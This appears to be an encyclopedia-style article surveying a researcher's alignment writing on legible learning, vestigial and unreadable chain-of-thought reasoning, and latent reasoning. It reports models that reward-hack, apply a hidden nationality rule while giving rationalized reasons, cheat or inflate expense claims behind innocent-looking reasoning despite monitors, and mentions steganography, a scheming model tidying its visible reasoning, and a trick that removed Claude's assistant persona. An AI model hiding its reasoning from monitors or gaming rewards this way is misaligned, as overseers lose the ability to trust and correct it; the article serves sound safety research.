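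GEPA has no counterpart to the first term. It searches for whatever prompt earns the most reward, and a person or a model judges the result afterward. The advantage of judging afterward is that a prompt earns no extra reward for looking innocent. If plausibility were part of the score, the optimizer could start to favor wording that hides a hack from the people judging it. With both approaches, language may be a poor medium for some kinds of knowledge. Photographs teach dog breeds better than a written guide does, for example, and *Imitative Generalisation* considers using an annotated neural network in place of text.

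Biddulph calls the broader family of methods legible learning, meaning training that stores its updates in a form people can read. Besides prompts, it includes scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model one or more times to complete a task. Biddulph and Carroll expect optimized scaffolds to be readable in much the same way as optimized prompts. In a forum comment, Biddulph suggested having an optimizer write a scaffold that gets a trusted model to act like a more capable model that nobody fully trusts. The trusted model might be a small one or one without RL on the task. Tests on held-out tasks would measure how much reward the scaffold earns or how closely its outputs match the untrusted model's. Other ideas for closing the gap with RL include training the optimizer with RL and training the teacher to explain what it has learned. Training the optimizer is somewhat risky because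 rewarding only performance would not keep its prompts readable. Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that prompts can in principle be unreadable, since other methods already produce random-looking strings that control a model's behavior, but they saw no completely uninterpretable prompts from GEPA.

A more immediate application is to repair the training tasks. If an optimized prompt describes an exploit, developers can remove the flaw before they train any model with RL, for instance by deleting accidental hints from the questions or hiding the model's self-criticism from the grader. This is less demanding than deploying a sanitized prompt, because the optimized prompt only has to reveal a flaw the developers had missed, not match RL's performance or be free of remnants. So far, Biddulph and Carroll have shown this only with flaws they built in themselves.

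A further post on research directions in legible learning, promised in the February announcement, had not appeared by early June 2026. Biddulph's forum page lists three posts between the announcement and June 2, all on other subjects.

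## Arguments in forum posts and the replies to them

Most of Biddulph's public writing on AI is on LessWrong, where anyone can register, post and comment, and readers vote posts up or down. The Alignment Forum is a sister site for technical alignment work where only approved members can post directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong. Neither site requires peer review, so readers usually criticize posts in the comments. In his posts, Biddulph mostly argues from other people's experiments.

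The most developed of these arguments is *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (April 2025). Biddulph had assumed that RL would make a model's chain of thought efficient, with every word helping it reach the answer. He came to think that much of the text is left over from training and no longer needed, and he called this vestigial reasoning. He was "pretty confident" that this improved on his earlier view, but he thought parts of the post might be wrong and asked for more experiments.

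### How useless text survives training

RL on a language model often gives a single reward for a whole response. Training then moves the model's weights in the direction

$$A\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the word at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that word, given the preceding ones. $A$ measures how much better the response scored than other responses to the same prompt. The same $A$ multiplies the term for every word, so an idle remark before a correct answer gets as much reinforcement as the remark that led to the answer.

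In Biddulph's example, a model decides on loan applications and is rewarded for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans, without being told the rule. Suppose it writes eight responses about one Canadian applicant. Four approve the loan and score 3, and four reject it and score 1. The average is 2, so $A$ is +1 for the approvals and −1 for the rejections. If three of the approvals and one of the rejections praise the applicant's steady job, training makes that praise more likely for Canadians, although the job has nothing to do with the rule. If the praise were equally common in approvals and rejections, training would leave it about as common as before.

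Meanwhile, the model learns to approve Canadians. It can write that the applicant is Canadian and reason from there, or it can use the nationality without writing it down, in a single pass through its network as it answers. Early in training, mentioning nationality may go with correct answers, so RL reinforces it. Once the model does equally well without the mention, both routes earn the same reward, and RL no longer favors the readable one. Biddulph thinks the model will then keep whatever mix of the two it has when training settles. This could explain a result from Anthropic, where RL made a model slightly more likely to disclose that it had used a leaked test answer, but the improvement soon leveled off.

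Biddulph wrote that he had given RL too much credit, partly because of feats like AlphaGo's Move 37. He now compared it to evolution, which can find excellent solutions and still leave the retina wired backward. Six weeks later, Biddulph put the question to the forum directly in *What was so great about Move 37?*

### The loan study

The example comes from Arditi and colleagues' *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), a preliminary study that Biddulph had commented on in draft. They modeled their data on the MONA paper's description, but their experiment differs in that the model reasons and decides in one response, no monitor penalizes mentions of nationality, and the applicant's finances do not predict the correct answer. They trained a mid-sized open chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and rewarded it for the correct recommendation and the required format, regardless of its reasoning.

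The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, mostly in a recap of the application, compared with 42.8% before training. Its arguments did change. When the researchers gave it two applications identical except for nationality, both from people spending $1,090 a year more than they earned, it called the shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

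Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on other attributes, such as income or gender. Training tended to make the model cite an attribute more often if citing it had correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. Biddulph's account predicts this, because under a rule that approves only people who spend more than they earn, for example, an untrained model that mentions income will probably treat a surplus as good and answer wrongly. The shifts were modest, though, and the language model that counted citations looked at one response at a time, so it could not detect that the trained model was calling every surplus too small and every deficit negligible.

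Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give similar answers without any reasoning, and Arditi tested this by forcing the model to answer immediately. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 73.6% with the original instructions, and to 81.3% with instructions that did not ask for reasoning. Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was vestigial and attributed the drop to the unfamiliar format. This interpretation is generous to his hypothesis, because the model kept only about half of its advantage over guessing with the original instructions, and a little under two thirds with the others. Guessing would score about 50%, since about half of the applicants were Canadian.

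Another test in the study is further evidence against the term "vestigial". Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning and had the model recommend again. If the reasoning had no influence, every recommendation should have flipped, but about 85% stayed the same. A commenter replied that the model may choose its answer before it writes anything, then infer that answer from its own rationalization because that is easier than finding one word in the application. The rationalization and the nationality always agreed in training, so the model never had to learn which to rely on. Arditi and colleagues accepted this explanation. When they let the model add to the old reasoning before answering, as the commenter had suggested, the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%.

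These results fit a model that relies on its chain of thought when it is there but can often reach the same answer without it. "Redundant" describes that chain of thought better than "vestigial" does, and Biddulph's own summary allows for this reading, since he writes that the chain of thought and the model's internal processing may be duplicating work.

### The length penalty objection

In the main objection, a commenter doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive if long responses were penalized, inputs were like those in training, and the reward was based purely on outcomes. The commenter suspected that Biddulph's examples all failed to meet one of the last two conditions. In one example, OpenAI had trained a model on programming tasks with a reward that depended on the reasoning as well as the outcome, because a monitor penalized any mention of cheating. The model wrote long, apparently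 sincere attempts at the problem, then cheated anyway.

The loan study meets every condition except the length penalty. Its reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, and its test applicants came from the same distribution as the training applicants.

Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably fix vestigial reasoning. He noted that it is technically a form of process supervision, which means rewarding how a model reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. He had already advised against a length penalty in the post, because a model under pressure to be brief might learn steganography, the hiding of information in ordinary-looking text. He also saw some value in vestigial reasoning, since with a length penalty the loan model would probably stop writing any reasoning, and a monitor would have nothing to read. He compared vestigial reasoning to fossils, which biologists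 find useful even though they do not match living animals.

In the loan study, a monitor would need to compare matched responses about Canadians and Americans to see the double standard, because a single response gives no hint of the rule. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a related defense of monitoring in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It proposes treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning, which can be informative without being a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

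Others in the discussion brought up a disagreement about how brevity affects honesty. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had argued that models should babble freely, because a model that routinely chooses its words with care could also choose them to avoid suspicion. Lukas Finnveden had pointed out that a longer text has more room for a hidden message.

Later experiments give the objector some support. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* found evidence that a length penalty made reasoning more faithful on one test, which plants hints in multiple-choice questions and does not measure steganography. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared several ways of controlling length and found that accuracy in mathematics and programming peaked at an intermediate length. But the model's most common answer over repeated attempts kept improving as responses got longer,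 so the extra text had some effect.

The condition about outcome-based reward offers less protection than it seems to. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments with a penalty on certain words in a model's final output. Each word depends on the words before it, so harmless-looking reasoning can make a harmless-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces that reasoning too. This is close to Biddulph's mechanism, and it can happen without a monitor on the chain of thought.

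Another limit is the difficulty of the task. One commenter asked about a 20-line proof that no model could produce in a single pass. Biddulph answered, without citing an experiment, that a model might work out five lines at a time internally and still write all 20. Another commenter had trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding larger payments and using a monitor to penalize explicit plans to lie. The model inflated its claims while writing innocent-sounding reasoning, and it kept inflating them when the commenter deleted that reasoning. The commenter had failed to produce bad behavior that both required planning and persisted despite the monitor. The direct evidence for vestigial reasoning therefore comes from decisions simple enough for a model to make without writing anything down.

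### Strange and unreadable text

In October 2025, a researcher finishing a paper on unreadable chains of thought called Biddulph's post the only other clear description of the idea they had seen. The researcher favored a variant in which the odd words carry no reasoning but still help a little, perhaps because each one gives the model another pass through its network. Deleting them would then slightly reduce performance.

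OpenAI's o3 model produced the strangest examples, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had also seen mixed languages and gibberish in its early reasoning model R1-Zero, and added training on readable reasoning for the successor, R1. In a 2026 forum debate, a co-author of a study of o3 argued that RL makes words drift from their usual meanings unless developers counteract it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied that o3 was the exception and that other companies' models, some more capable, wrote mostly ordinary English. nostalgebraist had also repeated the unreadability experiment on R1 through a different provider and got far less unreadable text and higher accuracy, so some of the original result may have come from how the original provider ran the model.

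On balance, this evidence favors Biddulph's claim that RL does not reliably tidy up a chain of thought. It gives weaker support to the claim that the leftover text is useless, since the o3 researcher found that some of the odd terms were useful. The same researcher traced o3's extreme repetition mostly to later safety training, which is not the mechanism Biddulph describes. The evidence also does not settle the argument about length penalties. The o3 researcher believed that companies commonly use them, and an OpenAI model's habit of dropping words like "the" looks like a response to one. Biddulph had noticed that habit and offered another explanation, that responses that run out of space get no reward.

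### Earlier posts on readable reasoning

Biddulph had been writing about the subject since at least October 2024, when he posted *5 ways to improve CoT faithfulness*. That post links to nostalgebraist's *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), which anticipates part of the later argument. In it, nostalgebraist pointed out that experimenters usually test whether a model's answer depends only on its written reasoning. A model can fail that test on an easy question without its reasoning being misleading, because it can produce the answer without the text, which then just reports it. On harder problems, any result that one step passes to the next has to go through the written text, where people can read it.

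Researchers have since tried to train for faithfulness directly. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when its reasoning lets a second model predict how the first would answer altered versions of the question. The loan model's reasoning would presumably score poorly, since nobody could tell from it that changing the nationality would change the decision.

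Biddulph wrote *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* (January 2025) in response to COCONUT, a method from researchers at Meta. The post considers what would happen if models stopped reasoning in words. An ordinary model reduces its internal state to one word after each pass through the network and then reads that word back in. COCONUT feeds the internal state itself, a long list of numbers, into the next pass. The researchers started with reasoning written by humans and replaced it step by step with these "continuous thoughts".

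COCONUT averaged 8.2 passes on a set of elementary school math problems, compared with 25.0 for written reasoning, but its accuracy was eight percentage points lower. It did better than written reasoning on two logic tests, one of which the researchers had made for the paper. They also found signs that it could explore several lines of reasoning at once. Biddulph noted in a footnote that a version with meaningless pause markers in place of continuous thoughts did about as well on one of these tests, so the gain may not have come from the continuous thoughts.

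Biddulph's main worry was that such methods would replace readable text with an "inscrutable vector". The researchers could make COCONUT switch to English partway through a problem, which reveals some of its thinking, but a scheming model could detect which mode it was in and tidy up its English for human readers. He also worried that language might limit models. If some useful thoughts are hard to put into words, such as the geometric pictures behind some proofs, companies that insisted on readable reasoning would fall behind.

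Biddulph proposed that AI companies avoid COCONUT, since models with readable reasoning are also easier to train and debug. If companies would not avoid it, governments could create incentives for interpretable reasoning, preferably before companies had invested in the alternative. He conceded that a law to this effect would be hard to enforce, because a model can learn to give plausible explanations unrelated to its answers. As a last resort, researchers could adapt their tools for reading a network's internal activity. He was reluctant to work on making COCONUT easier to interpret, because that might encourage companies to adopt it.

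Two months later, Arike (2025) reviewed the growing research on such methods in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*. nostalgebraist asked in reply whether latent reasoning would replace written reasoning or work alongside it. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* argues against Biddulph's position, but gives its own argument about an 80% chance of being wrong. It also notes that the best public latent reasoning models were still about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) have begun to test how well people can interpret COCONUT and a related model, CODI, in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

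The policy discussion has moved toward disclosure. Redwood Research, which Biddulph later worked with as an Astra fellow, has proposed that AI companies reveal how much hidden reasoning their models' designs allow. Redwood's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts a 2026 proposal from Google DeepMind to estimate how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. A company could report this estimate whether or not its model explains itself honestly, which avoids the enforcement problem Biddulph saw in a law about explanations.

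### Amplifiers and assistants

Other posts by Biddulph are about what AI systems are and what they are for. He titled two early ones with their claims: *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research: we need data!* (January 2023) and *OpenAI's Sora is an agent* (February 2024), which is about a model that generates video.

Companies usually train a chatbot to behave like a helpful person with its own character. In *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* (June 2025), Biddulph proposed training it instead to predict what the user would produce with more time, energy or money. Asked for an essay on the Civil War, it would write the one the user would have written after several hours of research. He expected this to be safer because the model would be predicting something real, which it could get right or wrong. He argued that a perfect autocomplete would turn on its user only if the user was about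 to type something to that effect.

The advantage shrinks as the imagined resources grow. A model that predicts a few hours of the user's own work stays close to reality but cannot exceed human ability. If the user had an imaginary million dollars, they would hire people, and the model would have to simulate those people too, including any who might deceive their employer. Biddulph treats the ordinary assistant as the extreme case, an unpaid stranger who does everything for unknown reasons. He also guessed that RL would lead to reward hacking sooner when it starts from such a vaguely defined character, but he did not test this.

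He tried the idea on a small scale. He used another user's trick to get Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to drop its assistant persona. He then gave it samples of his writing and an outline, and it drafted parts of the post. He still had to edit heavily and write some sections himself.

In the best reply, a commenter asked how Biddulph knew that the assistant persona was gone, since the assistant might have been imitating a base model (a language model that has not yet been trained to be a chatbot). The commenter suggested having it produce random numbers or surnames, because chatbots tend to repeat a few answers while base models give more varied ones. This objection is a serious problem for the demonstration, since good imitation of Biddulph's style does not show that the persona was gone. It matters less for the proposal itself, which is about how to train a model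 in the first place.

### Fiction and utopia

*The Terrarium* (March 2026) was the highest-scored post on Biddulph's forum page as of June 2026, with 582 points compared with 68 for the post on vestigial reasoning. It is a short story written as a chat log. More than 12,000 copies of one AI model live in a closed society where they earn credits by solving open mathematical problems. A new agent has about seven half-hour periods to find an income before its credits run out. The narrator almost signs a contract with a charming explorer called Gulliver, who turns out to be a dead agent's memories, doctored by a swindler. Four newcomers then give up their own futures to bring back the original.

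Biddulph wrote in the comments that this was not his ideal future, and that he would prefer the agents to reason in readable text, which they do not. He had designed their world to be relatively safe all the same. Agents carry their memories from one period to the next only as stored files, and the price of storing a file depends on how surprising a reference language model finds it:

$$-\sum_t \log_2 P(w_t\mid w_{<t}).$$

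A word costs one unit if the reference model gives it a probability of 1 in 2, and ten units if the probability is 1 in 1,024. Compressed or encrypted text looks random, so it is expensive to store. One reader objected that the charge would also penalize unconventional thinking. Biddulph replied that RL often includes a similar penalty, which in practice mostly prevents ungrammatical text, and that the designers would have to tune the price. The reader also suggested that agents could save money by storing only the words the reference model would not have predicted, and Biddulph conceded that something like this might work.

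The design in the story applies the idea behind legible learning to the agents' memories. The story is not a forecast, and its plot cannot show that such a system would be safe. He recommended writing such scenarios to think through how groups of AI agents might behave, and wanted to see other people try it.

*My favorite depiction of utopia* (June 2026), the second-highest-scored post on the page, links to a long online document. Biddulph's title expresses a preference among imagined futures, not a prediction. *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026) links to an essay by David Bessis, so the argument is Bessis's.
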